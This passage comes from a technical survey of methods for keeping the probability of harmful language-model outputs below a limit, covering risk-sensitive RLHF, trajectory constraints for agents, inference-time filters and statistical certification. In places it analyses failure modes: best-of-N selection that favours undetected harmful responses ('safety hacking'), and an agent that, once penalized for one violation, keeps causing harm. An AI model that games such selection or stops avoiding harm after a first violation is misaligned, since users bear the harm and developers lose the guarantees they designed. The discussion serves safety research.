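- Before the first token, the worst 20% consists of 10% at +1 and 10% at −1, which averages zero.

The policy passes a limit of zero on the nested CVaR, but its violation probability is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5%, which is above 20%. The CVaR of the whole response is +1, so an ordinary CVaR constraint would reject the policy.

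A nested measure can also be far too strict. If a response is harmful only when two choices in a row go wrong, each with a 10% chance, the probability of harm is 1%. When harm scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes is 0.05 for the whole response, but the nested version is 0.25. Each further step can multiply the overstatement again, and a response has hundreds of steps.

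### Improving on a reference model

The newest of the five methods compares entire distributions of harm scores. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, start from first-order stochastic dominance. For harm scores, the new policy π is better than a reference policy π_ref in this sense if

P[c > t] under π ≤ P[c > t] under π_ref, for every level t.

Equivalently, each quantile of the new policy's scores is at or below the same quantile of the reference's scores. (The 95% quantile is the level that 95% of scores stay at or below.)

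This covers every threshold at once, but how much it limits harm depends on the reference model. In the paper's experiment, 45% of the reference model's responses were harmful, so dominance would guarantee only that the new model's rate is at most 45%. It would guarantee a 5% limit only if the reference model already met that limit. The comparison also pools all prompts, so it could miss an increase in harm on some prompts that is offset by a decrease on others.

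Full dominance is also needlessly strict about harmless responses. It doesn't allow the score at any quantile to rise from the reference's −20 to −10, even though both scores are far below the threshold for harm.

The method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a looser constraint. Let Q(q) be the score at quantile q. RAD requires

∫ w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where the weights w(q) determine which quantiles count most and κ is the required improvement. The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any deterioration. Suppose the reference scores −1 on 99% of its responses and +1 on the rest, and the new policy scores −12 on 95% and +50 on the rest. With equal weights, the improvement is 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which meets the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used. The violation probability has risen from 1% to 5%, and the violations are much worse.

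Chittepu and colleagues recognize that meeting the constraint doesn't prove dominance. Their guarantee that risk falls by the full amount κ assumes that no quantile gets worse, and they say that deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges. They report only the net difference between improvements and deteriorations, which can't confirm that deterioration approaches zero. If no quantile gets worse, RAD with equal weights is a limit on the average. They therefore gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 for comparison, since the reference's average was about zero.

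Putting all of RAD's weight on the upper tail gives a CVaR constraint, and putting it all on one quantile gives a value-at-risk constraint, which can express a chance constraint exactly. If that quantile is 1 − α, and κ is the reference's score there minus the threshold τ, then RAD requires P[c > τ] ≤ α. Scores at other quantiles cannot offset a failure to meet this requirement.

To train with these constraints, RAD samples responses, estimates the quantiles of both policies and gives each response credit for every quantile it doesn't exceed. The size of each credit comes from a smoothed version of optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another.

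Chittepu and colleagues used RAD to train Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, with seven choices of weights and three random seeds for each. According to the cost model, 3% of test responses were harmful with CVaR weights, 8% with equal weights, 12% with weights near a single quantile, and between 4% and 6% with the other four choices. Safe RLHF left 7% harmful. The single-quantile version, which is the closest to a chance constraint, did worst and was the least stable, with a standard deviation of 10 points, perhaps because it relies on so small a part of the distribution.

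These experiments measured the tail directly. Training with CVaR weights, which target the tail, led to clearly lower tail risk than Safe RLHF, even though the average harm score was higher. The resulting model was somewhat less helpful, since the reward model more often scored the Safe RLHF model's responses higher.

The gains were smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. A version with exponentially increasing weights did better, rated less harmful on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%.

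### How often the trained models were still harmful

Three of the papers counted harmful responses, which allows a comparison with Safe RLHF. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Method and test | Judge | Before | Safe RLHF | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePO, Alpaca-7B | cost model used in training | 56.0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| RePO, Alpaca-7B | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| RePO, Llama-3.2-3B | cost model used in training | 58.4 | 23.3 | 8.5 |
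| RePO, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-4o | 78.0 | 54.1 | 31.4 |
| RAD with CVaR weights, Qwen2.5-3B | cost model used in training | 45 | 7 | 3 |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF, 120 jailbreak prompts | its own cost model | – | 81.7 | 11.7 |

In the first row, Alpaca-7B's average harm score was only slightly lower after RePO (−13.9) than after Safe RLHF (−12.5), but its harm rate was less than half as high. This supports the case against relying on averages to limit harm. RePO also increased the average reward slightly, while Safe RLHF reduced it.

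It is less clear that counting only the positive part caused the improvement. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of that one change, but the methods also differed in that RePO's penalty could never decrease. Safe RLHF stops pushing the average harm score down once it is below the limit of zero. The average here was far below zero, so a stricter limit might have closed part of the gap. For Llama-3.2-3B, the two methods also used different learning rates.

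RePO's harm rate depended heavily on the test. The trained Alpaca-7B's harm rate was about seven times as high with GPT-4o as the judge as with the cost model. The GPT-4o test used mostly different, often malicious, prompts, so the difference isn't all due to the judge. Still, a developer who trained against the cost model and used it to measure a 3.9% harm rate might have claimed that Alpaca-7B met a 5% limit, even though it far exceeded that limit on the other prompts.

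The jailbreak figures for Certifiable Safe RLHF come from the same cost model that guided its training, which favors the method. Human reviews of 1,000 other prompts allow a rougher but more independent estimate. Reviewers confirmed 842 of its responses as safe and found 56 harmful ones among those its cost model had passed, so between 5.6% and 15.8% were harmful. For Safe RLHF, the range is 7.2% to 28.6%. When people compared the two methods' responses to 1,172 prompts, they found Certifiable Safe RLHF's less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's less harmful 455 times. The result was much closer against SACPO, which aligns a model for helpfulness and safety in separate steps, at 554 to 509.

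Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, and left separating the two effects to future work. Since their penalty still acts on an average, the better labels may well account for most of the gain.

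## How does the chance of harm add up over a conversation, an agent task or many users?

The training methods described so far judge a single response, but people hold long conversations with language models and give agents tasks that take dozens of actions. A developer may then want to limit the chance that anything harmful happens in the whole trajectory, the full sequence of turns or actions. With a tolerance of δ, trajectory safety requires

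P[no step of the trajectory is harmful] ≥ 1 − δ.

A limit of δ on each step separately is much weaker than a limit of δ on the whole task. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions per task and each action has a 1% chance of being harmful. The share of tasks with at least one harmful action can then be anywhere from 1%, if the harmful actions all occur in the same tasks, to 50%, if no task contains more than one.

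### Dividing a tolerance among the steps

To guarantee trajectory safety from the harm probabilities of the steps, p₁ to pₙ, a developer can use the union bound:

P[at least one harmful step] ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The probability of any harm in a trajectory is at most the sum of the p's, where each p is the probability that a given step is harmful. The number of harmful steps is at least 1 if there is any harm and 0 if there is none, so its average is at least the probability of any harm. That average equals the sum of the p's, however the steps depend on each other.

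The developer can therefore divide δ among the steps. For 50 steps and a δ of 1%, each step gets 0.02% if the shares are equal. Unequal shares work too, as long as they add up to δ. If an agent reads 49 files and then deletes one, the developer could allow 0.01% for each reading step and 0.51% for the deletion.

If the steps are independent, the chance of harm is exactly

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

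At 0.02% a step, this product formula gives 0.995% over 50 steps, barely below the union bound of 1%. At 1% a step, it gives 39.5% instead of 50%, but the lower figure is only safe to use if the steps are independent. For example, if no task contains more than one harmful action, the true probability is 50%. Independence is implausible for a language model because each step depends on the model's earlier output. The formula is exact under any dependence if each p is the chance of harm given that no earlier step was harmful, but those conditional probabilities are harder to measure.

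The budget also depends on what counts as a step. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which every token is a step, with a limit on the expected cost. Dividing a 1% tolerance equally over a 500-token answer would allow 0.002% per token, and it's hard to say what makes a single token harmful.

The same problem can arise with whole actions. An agent might list a company's files, compress them and upload the archive to an outside address. Each action is routine, but together they may be a theft. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) argues that the safety of such agents depends on the whole trajectory, because evidence of risk can be spread over many turns. If the judge evaluates each action alone and labels them all harmless, the union bound puts the chance of harm at zero even though the theft has happened.

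The judge can instead score the complete trajectory. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) evaluates an agent's safety from its full sequence of actions and observations, and *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) gives one harmfulness score to a finished conversation. A chance constraint can limit how often this score exceeds a threshold. If the developer still wants a label for each step, the judge can label a step harmful when the trajectory up to and including that step is harmful, but a trajectory that turns harmful at step 10 of 50 then contains 41 harmful steps.

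### Limiting the average share of harmful steps

Reinforcement learning is well suited to costs that add up over steps, but trajectory safety is not a sum. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, replaced it with a limit on the average share of harmful steps. They number the steps from 0 to T, so there are T + 1 of them, and require

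average share of harmful steps ≤ δ / (T + 1).

Multiplying both sides by T + 1 shows that the expected number of harmful steps is at most δ. By the union bound, the chance of any harm is then at most δ, so every policy within this limit is trajectory-safe.

A policy can meet the trajectory limit but fail the average-share limit. Suppose δ is 1%, and 1% of trajectories are harmful at all 50 steps while the rest are harmless. This policy meets the trajectory limit exactly, but its average share of harmful steps is 1%, which is 50 times the average-share limit of 0.02%.

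Chen and colleagues, whose work on trajectory safety came up in connection with the duality gap, bounded how much reward this extra strictness can cost. Every trajectory-safe policy has an average share of at most δ, since even in a bad trajectory the share cannot exceed 100%. The best trajectory-safe policy therefore earns no more than the best policy under an average-share limit of δ. Going from the strict limit to that one loosens it by δ·T/(T + 1). The optimal penalty weight for the strict limit, λ̂, caps how much reward each unit of loosening can add. So the strict limit costs at most

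λ̂ · δ · T/(T + 1),

assuming that the parameters can represent every policy.

This bound can range from exact to useless. Suppose the cautious and bold models from the earlier example, with usefulness scores of 60 and 80, work as agents, and the bold one causes harm in 2% of its 50-step tasks. If at most 1% of trajectories may cause harm, splitting tasks evenly between the two models again gives an average usefulness of 70.

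- If the bold agent's bad tasks are harmful at every step, its average share is 2%. The strict limit of 0.02% then lets it handle only 1% of tasks, and usefulness falls to 60.2. The penalty weight is 20/0.02 = 1,000, so the bound is 9.8, which is exactly the loss.
- If each bad task contains only one harmful step, the average share is 0.04%. An even split passes and nothing is lost. But the penalty weight is now 50,000 and the bound is 490, far more than the agents' entire usefulness.

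A language-model developer could probably tell from logged trajectories which of these cases is closer to what happens in practice. The average share is a poor substitute for the trajectory limit if harm usually persists once it starts, for instance because a user who gets one harmful answer keeps asking for more.

### A gradient for the whole trajectory

Training can also work on the trajectory probability directly. Let G be 1 if every step is harmless and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe trajectory is then the average of G, and the score-function formula applies to it just as it does to a single response. Chen and colleagues obtained

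∇P[safe trajectory] = E[G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ is the situation in which the agent takes it.

An ordinary policy gradient credits each action only with the rewards that follow it, but here every action gets the same credit, G, because a trajectory that was harmful at step 3 stays unsafe whatever the agent does later. The estimate from a single trajectory is therefore zero unless all its steps are harmless. If an untrained agent has an independent 10% chance of harm at each of 50 steps, only about one trajectory in 194 contributes to the safety part of the update.

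A language model that rarely causes harm has a different problem. Nearly all of its trajectories are safe and contribute to the update, but each contribution mostly reflects which harmless trajectory the model happened to produce. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from G leaves only the contributions from harmful trajectories, which are rare, so there is again a shortage of examples.

To reduce the noise, Chen and colleagues replace part of G with a prediction. In their second version, the weight on the action at step t is zero if harm has already occurred, and otherwise is the estimated probability that the rest of the trajectory will be harmless. A trajectory that first turns harmful at step 31 can still provide a signal about the earlier actions. They prove that these weights vary less than G, but acknowledge that the proof leaves out the factor ∇log π, so it doesn't establish that the whole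 gradient is less noisy.

For a conversation, a critic would have to use the exchange so far to predict the chance of harm later. If harm is so rare that the critic's training data contains none, it might predict safety at every point. The safety part of the update would then average zero.

The experiments used simulated vehicles, not language models. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft had to land while staying within a speed limit at every step, for up to 1,000 steps, and the target was for 95% of trajectories to be safe. PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 are navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard collection of tests. The table gives the percentage of safe trajectories, and its last row shows results for the second version of the gradient.

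| Constraint | Lunar Lander | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.3 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| average or cumulative cost | 89.0 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| whole trajectory | 95.3 | 94.3 | 99.1 |

In Lunar Lander, the simple gradient reached 93.3%. On CarGoal1, the agent with the trajectory constraint also earned almost twice the reward of the agent with the cumulative one (14.6 against 7.9), though the unconstrained agent earned 17.7. On PointGoal1, the two constrained agents earned similar rewards (6.8 with the trajectory constraint and 5.6 with the cumulative one), well below the unconstrained agent's 14.8. All three PointGoal1 results varied widely between runs.

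The comparison with the cumulative constraint is imperfect. Any policy that met the strict average-share limit in Lunar Lander would be safe at least 95% of the time, so the baseline, which was safe 89.0% of the time, must either have had a looser limit or have failed to meet it. On the Safety Gym tasks, the two constrained agents also used different learning algorithms. With a tolerance of 5%, harmful trajectories are common enough to learn from, which would not be true at the lower rates that a developer of a chat service might want.

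### Recording harm and charging for it once

The average-share limit is too strict because it charges for every harmful step. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, charge only once. They add a flag b to the description of the situation. It starts at 1, and after each step

b ← b × 1[the step is harmless].

Once a step is harmful, b becomes 0 and stays there. At the end, b is 1 if the whole trajectory was harmless and 0 if it wasn't, so trajectory safety is the same as

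E[1 − b] ≤ δ.

This is an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a single cost applied at the end. The policy with 1% of its trajectories harmful at all 50 steps now has an expected cost of 1% and satisfies the constraint. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) uses the same method. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) instead applies the cost at the first violation, so the cost adds up over the steps and no fixed end is needed.

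The flag matters for robots because their policies often react only to the current situation, which may not show whether harm has already occurred. A language model that reads the full history doesn't need a separate flag if the history reveals the harm. But the software running a long agent task may drop or summarize old turns to save space, and that software would then have to keep the flag. With the history or the flag available, the earlier results about mixtures apply to whole trajectories. Schmid and colleagues show that the best policy can be achieved by choosing at random between at most two deterministic policies before the first step.

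In one of their simulations, a vehicle had to cross an area where the lowest-cost positions were off limits. With a required safety of 60%, the policy with the flag had a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the policy based on the union bound. The gap narrowed at stricter safety requirements, so the flag's advantage would probably be smaller at the low tolerances that suit language models.

Penalizing only the first violation gives an agent no incentive to avoid later ones. Schmid and colleagues found that their vehicle, once inside the forbidden area, kept driving through it, whereas the policy penalized for every step there left quickly. An agent that had deleted one customer's records could similarly delete all the others without further penalty. Schmid and colleagues call such behavior controversial for many applications and say that their formulation suits constraints that no longer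 matter after a violation. A developer could have the software stop the task at the first harmful action, if a monitor can detect it, or add a limit on the expected number of harmful steps.

The agent may also use up its allowed chance of harm when doing so improves its objective. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to succeed 60% of the time while saving energy. The standard policy sometimes abandoned a delivery because failing used little energy. Their alternative minimizes only the energy used in successful trajectories, which lowered that figure from 21.8 to 19.7. For a language-model agent with nonnegative rewards, a similar change would be to give no reward for any trajectory that contains harm. The agent could then no longer gain reward from a harmful shortcut, although accidents would still count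 towards δ.

### From one conversation to a whole service

Even a low tolerance for harm per conversation may leave a frequent user with a high chance of encountering it. If 1% of conversations contain harm, independently of each other, someone who has 200 conversations in a year has an 87% chance of encountering harm at least once.

For a service that answers N independent queries, each with harm probability p, the expected number of harmful outputs is Np and the chance of at least one is

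1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

With p at one in a million, this gives:

| Queries | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of harmful outputs doesn't depend on whether the queries are independent, but the chance of at least one does. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safety training) spreads online, in which case 1,000 of the million queries produce harm, and that no harm occurs otherwise. The expected number is still one, but the chance of any harm is only 0.1%. The union bound holds under any kind of dependence, but for a million queries it shows only that the chance is at most 100%.

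To keep the chance of any harm at 1% over a million queries, however harms on different queries depend on each other, the per-response limit has to be one in 100 million. For a billion queries, it has to be one in 100 billion. No fixed limit p above zero is enough for unlimited use, because a model that just meets it has a (1 − p)^N chance of avoiding all harm over N independent queries, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Schmid and colleagues note that the same problem arises in robotics, where the probability that a robot stays safe forever is zero under mild assumptions. Engineers therefore often limit the risk at each step when a system has no fixed end.

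A limit that tightens with use can work in principle. If the t-th response may be harmful with probability at most δ/(t(t + 1)), the limits add up to δ over an unlimited number of responses. But with a δ of 1%, the limit for the millionth response is about one in 100 trillion, and a deployed model with fixed parameters doesn't become safer with each query. If responses are independent, the probabilities under any schedule have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, or harm becomes certain in the long run.

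Paternain and colleagues give a guarantee for tasks without a fixed end, but it lasts only until a time T that the developer chooses. They limit a discounted average, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The harmful share of this average must stay below

δ · γ^T · (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, protection up to step 50 requires a share below about one in 16,500. Protection up to step 1,000 requires a share below about one in 230 million, because discounting gives late steps so little weight.

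A developer can instead set a tolerance for a fixed period and calculate the per-response limit from it. With 100 million queries a month, a developer who accepts an average of five harmful outputs a month needs a limit of one in 20 million. Limiting the average makes sense for insults, where five are about five times as bad as one. If a single output could help someone kill thousands of people, the chance of at least one matters more than the average. To guarantee that this chance is at most 1% a month, however the queries depend on one another, the developer needs a limit of one in 10 billion. If the chance were 1% every month and the months were independent, the chance of at least one such output over ten years would be about 70%.

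## Can the limit be enforced while the model is answering?

Besides training the model, a developer can use software that checks responses while the model is answering and holds back those that look harmful. This doesn't change the model's parameters. The limit then applies to the responses users receive rather than to everything the model writes.

### What gets past a filter

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and a filter stops 90% of the harmful responses but also 5% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 responses, 1,000 are harmful, and 100 of those get through. So do 94,050 of the 99,000 harmless ones. The share of accepted responses that are harmful is

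100 / (100 + 94,050) ≈ 0.11%.

In general, if p is the harm probability, m the share of harmful responses that the filter misses and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly stops,

P[harmful | accepted] = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Such a filter requires little extra computation. If the software generates a new response whenever the filter blocks one, it generates about 1.06 responses on average for each one it accepts.

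But the 0.11% is an average over prompts. On a prompt where 99% of responses are harmful, the same filter accepts about 11% of responses, and 91% of those are harmful, so if the software keeps generating responses until one passes, the user will probably get a harmful one. If it refuses as soon as the filter rejects a response, the user gets a harmful one only 9.9% of the time.

Similar problems occur when models retry maths and programming tasks. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined maths solutions that an automatic checker had passed. The more attempts a model had needed, the more often the passed solution was wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern with programs that pass their tests but contain bugs. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, which leaves the hard tasks, where wrong solutions are more likely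 to pass. If a wrong solution would do enough harm, it is best not to attempt the task.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated checks of the same response are not independent, so they may not help either. If a filter passes a particular harmful response 60% of the time, a majority vote of three checks passes it 65% of the time.

A filter that waits for the complete response also wastes computation. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model (a classifier for harmful text) to check a response after each claim, which is roughly a sentence. When the guardrail flags a claim, the software rewrites only that claim. Kang and colleagues state that this produces the same distribution of responses as filtering complete ones, if at least one response can pass and any response containing a flagged claim is unacceptable.

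That isn't true in general. Suppose 1% of responses start with "Sure, here are the steps" and always continue with harmful instructions. A filter for complete responses discards 90% of these, including the opening. The claim-by-claim method accepts the opening and then rewrites the instructions until some version passes, so 1% of the delivered responses are harmful, the same as without a filter. The full method also perturbs the model's internal state when it gets stuck, which may sometimes prevent this. In tests on adversarial prompts, it had the lowest average risk of the six methods compared. However, both the measured risk and the paper's statistical certificate use a guardrail's score, so they don't count harm that the guardrail misses.

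### When the highest-scoring response is harmful

Many systems generate several responses, filter them and return the one with the highest reward. If the reward is independent of undetected harm, choosing by reward leaves the harmful share at 0.11%. But a reward model may favor responses that do exactly what the user asked, including harmful responses to harmful requests, which would raise that share.

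Suppose a harmful response that gets past the filter always has a higher reward than any harmless one. The system then returns a harmful response whenever at least one of its N candidates is harmful and undetected. With the filter above, this is true of 0.1% of responses, so the probability is

1 − 0.999^N,

which is 1.0% for ten candidates and 9.5% for 100. With ten candidates, users already receive harmful responses as often as they would from a single unfiltered response.

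*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves that the probability of returning a harmful response approaches 100% as the number of candidate responses, N, grows, if very high rewards are sufficiently more common among harmful responses that pass the filter than among harmless ones that pass it. This can happen even if harmful responses that pass the filter are very rare and both the filter and the reward model are accurate on average. In the paper's experiments with language models, the chance that an undetected harmful response outranked every safe candidate rose with N.

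One remedy is to limit how strongly the selection can favor any one response. If the system picks at random from the higher-scoring half of the accepted responses, no response's chance of selection more than doubles, so the harmful share can rise to at most 0.21%. Wachi and colleagues propose a smoother version, which gives higher-scoring responses more weight but limits how far the weights can depart from a random choice. This keeps the selection from greatly amplifying the harm that the filter missed, but doesn't remove it.

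### Certifying a prompt before answering it

Chance-constrained inference, the method that Mohandas proposes, tests a prompt before the system answers it. The system generates trial responses to the prompt one at a time, and a judge labels each. After n responses, of which a share Ĥ are violations, the system calculates a margin of error,

r = √(ln(2·log₂(2n) / η) / (2n)).

- If Ĥ + r ≤ α, it certifies the prompt, generates one more response and returns it.
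- If Ĥ − r > α, it rejects the prompt and returns no answer.
- Otherwise it continues, and if it reaches a maximum number of responses without a decision, it also returns no answer.

An ordinary margin of error is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A system that checks after every response has many chances to stop when its estimate is off by chance, so the log₂ term widens the margin. Mohandas's theorem limits the probability of a wrong decision on each prompt to at most η, however long the system samples.

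The experiments concern factual errors. Llama-3.3-70B answered questions with a limit of 40% on wrong answers, an η of 5% and at most 40 trial responses per question.

| Questions | Certified | Rejected | Average number of trial responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard (such as questions about future events) | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

These averages don't fit the published formula. With these settings, the system needs at least 17 responses to certify a question, even if all are correct, and at least 7 to reject one, even if all are wrong. The averages for easy and hard questions are below these minimums, so the experiments must have used a different margin or different settings.

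Mohandas also tested two simpler methods, which accept an answer if the model seems confident or if its repeated answers agree. They had error rates of 31% and 28%, compared with zero for chance-constrained inference, but both rates are also below the 40% limit, at least on average. The design doesn't guarantee zero errors, although Mohandas says it does, because the returned answer is a new one that the judge hasn't checked, to a question for which up to 40% of answers may be wrong.

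It would be safer to return one of the trial responses that the judge has already passed. Certification and filtering would then complement each other, because certification rejects prompts where most responses are harmful, and a filter is least reliable on those prompts.

The test applies to harm unchanged. Mohandas describes a version for graded severity, which limits P[c(x,y) > τ] for each prompt. The guarantee is meaningful only if the judge recognizes harm reliably and the trial responses are independent of each other and come from the same model and settings as the returned one. For an agent, the trials have to run in a simulation, because hundreds of real trials could do real damage, such as deleting files.

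The greatest obstacle is how small the limit is. At a limit of 1%, the formula requires about 32,000 harmless responses in a row to certify a prompt. Many of these responses are unnecessary, because the formula allows for far more random variation than rare events have. The zero-violation test for finished models needs only 299 harmless responses for the same limit and η, but that is still a lot of computation for one answer. The service could reuse a certificate when another user sends exactly the same prompt, but a paraphrase would need its own test.

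A developer who counts a refusal as harmless can manage with fewer. If the system answers only after n harmless trial responses, the probability that a request leads to a harmful answer is

p(1 − p)^n.

No prompt can both pass the test often and produce harm often, because a high p makes passing unlikely. With n = 37, the probability of passing and then producing a harmful response is below 1% for every prompt, although the share of harmful responses among the answers to a particular prompt can be higher.

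Abstention can also replace a judge. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes an algorithm that picks one of k models at random, draws a response from it, and calculates the response's probability under each model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k, so it rarely accepts a response that only one model is likely to write. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

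Kalai and colleagues prove that, with R rounds, the probability of a harmful response is at most R times the average for the safest s models. If two of three models each have a 0.01% chance of giving a harmful response, ten rounds keep the method's chance at or below 0.1%, whatever the third model does. But the method often abstains when the models assign very different probabilities to the same text, which even harmless models may do. It also offers little protection against a jailbreak that works on all the models.

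### Steering a response within a budget

The methods so far mostly accept or reject what the model writes. InferenceGuard, from Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, steers a response as the model writes it. Each response starts with a safety budget z of 10. The cost model from the Safe RLHF project scores the text token by token, and after each token

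z ← (z − c) / γ,

where c is the harm score and γ is a discount factor of 0.999. Like the flag that records past harm, z gives the search the information it needs to limit harm over the whole response.

The search works in blocks of 32 tokens. The software generates 128 continuations and extends the best quarter. Continuations that have used up their budget get a large penalty. In one version, a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters also predicts whether the budget will last to the end and how helpful the finished response will be. If no continuation is acceptable, the software tries once more, avoiding the tokens that the failed continuations used at the same positions.

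Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and on Beaver-7B-v3, which has it. The table compares the version with the critic with a simpler method that generates several complete responses and picks the most helpful one within the budget.

| Model and method | Responses within budget | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
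| Alpaca, best of 500 | 65.7% | 7.78 | 145 |
| Alpaca, InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver alone | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver, best of 200 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beaver, InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

The steering clearly works better than choosing among complete responses, and it takes less time. But "almost surely" means with probability one, and 9% of Alpaca's responses exceeded the budget.

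The claim rests on a theorem about an ideal version of the problem, in which exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. If the best policy has a finite average penalty, it must stay within the budget with probability one, since any chance of an infinite penalty would make the average infinite. The theorem is correct but adds little for text generation, because the software chooses every token and nothing outside its control can push a response over the budget. In that setting, the theorem means only that a perfect search will return a response within the budget if one exists.

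A suitable response probably exists for most prompts, since a plain refusal should normally stay within the budget. But the search can fail, because it samples only a few of the possible continuations and the critic can be wrong. When the second attempt also fails, the algorithm continues with over-budget text instead of refusing. Ji and colleagues could have guaranteed a rate of 100% by replacing every over-budget response with a fixed refusal.

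Even then, the guarantee would cover only what the cost model measures. The theory assumes that harm scores are never negative, but the average scores in the experiments are negative for both models under InferenceGuard. Unless the software sets negative scores to zero when it updates z, harmless text adds to the budget and can offset harmful text later in the response. The experiments also use the same cost model to guide the search and to grade the results. Safety hacking arises from searching through many continuations for a high reward, so an independent judge might find considerably more harm than the cost model did.

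### Compared with training

A developer trains the model once, but these checks have to run for every response. A simple filter adds one check and the occasional retry. With InferenceGuard, Beaver took more than 30 times as long to respond, and Alpaca about 65 times as long. Rewriting single claims takes less time. In tests by Kang and colleagues, picking the safest of ten complete responses took over 40 seconds, while their method took about seven, or less than five when it stored intermediate results.

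A service could reserve resource-intensive checks for risky prompts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes predicting, for each prompt, how many responses a model is likely to give before an unsafe one. The service would run stronger checks when the predicted number is low.

Strict checks also lead to needless refusals. Even a prompt with a harm probability of 0.1% fails the 299-response test 26% of the time. Training can reduce refusals by teaching a model to write better alternatives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. A harmful response earns no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe one earns more if it helps the user, even if only by suggesting a harmless alternative. A filter can't produce such an alternative if the model never writes one, but a developer can change the filter's threshold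 without retraining the model.

The two approaches work well together. If training lowers the harm probability from 1% to 0.1%, the filter from the first example lowers it to about 0.01%, provided it catches the remaining harm equally well. InferenceGuard likewise did better on Beaver than on Alpaca and took about half the time.

For some prompts, a model may have no response that passes. Unless further training changes that, the system can meet the limit only by abstaining. In a chat, it can show a fixed refusal. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them worse off than if it had never started, so its developer also needs to give it a safe way to stop at every step.

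## How can anyone check that the probability is below the limit?

Someone has to show that the finished system meets the limit, whether the developer trained the model to stay within it or put a filter in front of the model. Testing is easier than training because the system no longer changes in response to the results. A tester can treat the system as fixed, with some unknown probability p of giving a harmful response.

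### No harmful responses in N tests

The zero-failure test for choosing among finished models works for a single system too. The tester draws N prompts independently from the expected traffic, collects one response to each, and passes the system only if none is harmful. A system above the limit α passes with probability below (1 − α)^N, so 95% confidence requires

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α) ≈ 3/α.

| Limit | Harmless responses needed for 95% confidence |
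|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A test with 95% confidence passes a system above the limit at most one time in 20. This doesn't mean that a system that passed is 95% likely to be within the limit. If a developer tested 100 systems that were all slightly above the limit, about five would pass, and none of those five would be within it.

### When some of the responses are harmful

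Since the zero-failure test rejects many systems that are within the limit, a tester may prefer to allow a few harmful responses, using a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of N responses are harmful, the upper bound on p is the value at which k or fewer harmful responses would occur with probability η:

Σ C(N,i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N−i) = η, summed from i = 0 to k.

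With k = 0, this method is the same as the zero-failure test. It uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works even when harmful responses are too rare for the usual bell-curve approximation. The table shows what it requires for a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

| Harmful responses allowed | Tests needed | Chance that a system at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% |
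| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% |
| 3 | about 77,500 | 46% |
| 10 | about 169,600 | 77% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for zero harmful responses, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400 responses has given the system two chances to pass. A system exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

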